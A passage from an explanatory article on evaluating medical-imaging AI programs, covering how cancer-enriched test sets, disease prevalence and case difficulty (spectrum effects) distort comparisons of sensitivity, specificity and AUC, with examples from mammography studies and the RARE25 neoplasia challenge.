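So the size of the effect on radiologists is uncertain, and its direction may depend on what else differs between test and clinic. The possible effect still complicates any comparison on a test set enriched with cancers, because a program with a fixed threshold classifies each image the same way regardless of how many others show cancer. If such a program had a sensitivity and a specificity of 80% on Evans's mammograms, it would miss more cancers than the laboratory readers but raise fewer false alarms, so neither would be clearly better. Compared with the same hospital's radiologists in routine practice, it would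 find ten more of every 100 cancers with no more false alarms.

Reweighting the results to a realistic prevalence can't fix this, because the formula for predictive value still uses the physicians' sensitivity and specificity from the test. Matching thresholds, as PI-CAI did, helps if enrichment only makes physicians more willing to flag a scan, but not if it also makes them search more carefully.

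Comparisons between two groups of readers are safer. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* warns that the extra cancers may have made its readers more vigilant, so the rates at which they corrected errors don't apply to ordinary screening. But every arm of the study had the same enrichment, so the differences between arms should be more reliable than the rates themselves.

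Low prevalence could also make a program less helpful. A physician who reviewed only the images flagged by IMSY's program would see about 28 false alarms for each real neoplasia, compared with 100 normal images for each one if they reviewed every image. Neoplasia would still be rare among the flagged images, and the physician might start to dismiss the flags.

### Milder and harder cases

RARE25 varied how common neoplasia was but not how hard it was to see, because it drew each sample at random from the same 3,232 images. Clinics differ in both. A program that flags 95% of obvious neoplasia and 60% of subtle neoplasia would have lower sensitivity in a clinic where a larger share of the neoplasia is subtle.

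| | Share of neoplasia that is obvious | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Referral hospital | 80% | 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 60% = 88% |
| Routine surveillance clinic | 20% | 0.20 × 95% + 0.80 × 60% = 67% |

The program and its threshold are the same in both places, and the prevalence could be too, but sensitivity changes with the mix of patients who have the disease. Researchers call this a spectrum effect. Specificity likewise depends on the mix of patients without the disease, and even the AUC falls when positive cases are harder to tell from normal ones.

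Neoplasia is probably often harder to see where it is rarer. Patients are sent to a referral hospital because another physician has already seen something suspicious, so neoplasia there is both more common and easier to see. Regular surveillance is meant to catch it while it is still faint. In the example images that Jaspers and colleagues published, most programs missed the subtlest lesions, and all of them found the most obvious ones. The test also included only neoplasia that reviewers could see in the image, which may have inflated the programs' scores, much as the choice of biopsied lesions did in DermaSensor's study. If neoplasia in surveillance patients is subtler than in the test set, even 3.5% is optimistic, because a clinic would need a lower threshold to find 90% of it.

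UT's program had an average AUC of 0.946 in the team's own cross-validation on the training images, but only 0.771 on a separate development set. The team blamed differences in imaging between hospitals, though harder cases could have had the same effect. Rarer neoplasia can't explain the fall, since prevalence doesn't affect the AUC. On the final test, UT's AUC was within about 0.3% of the winner's.

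If a clinic knew a program's sensitivity for obvious and subtle neoplasia separately, it could estimate how the program would perform on its own patients, as in the table. Jaspers and colleagues report results by visibility for only five example images, so nobody can yet make that estimate for the RARE25 programs.
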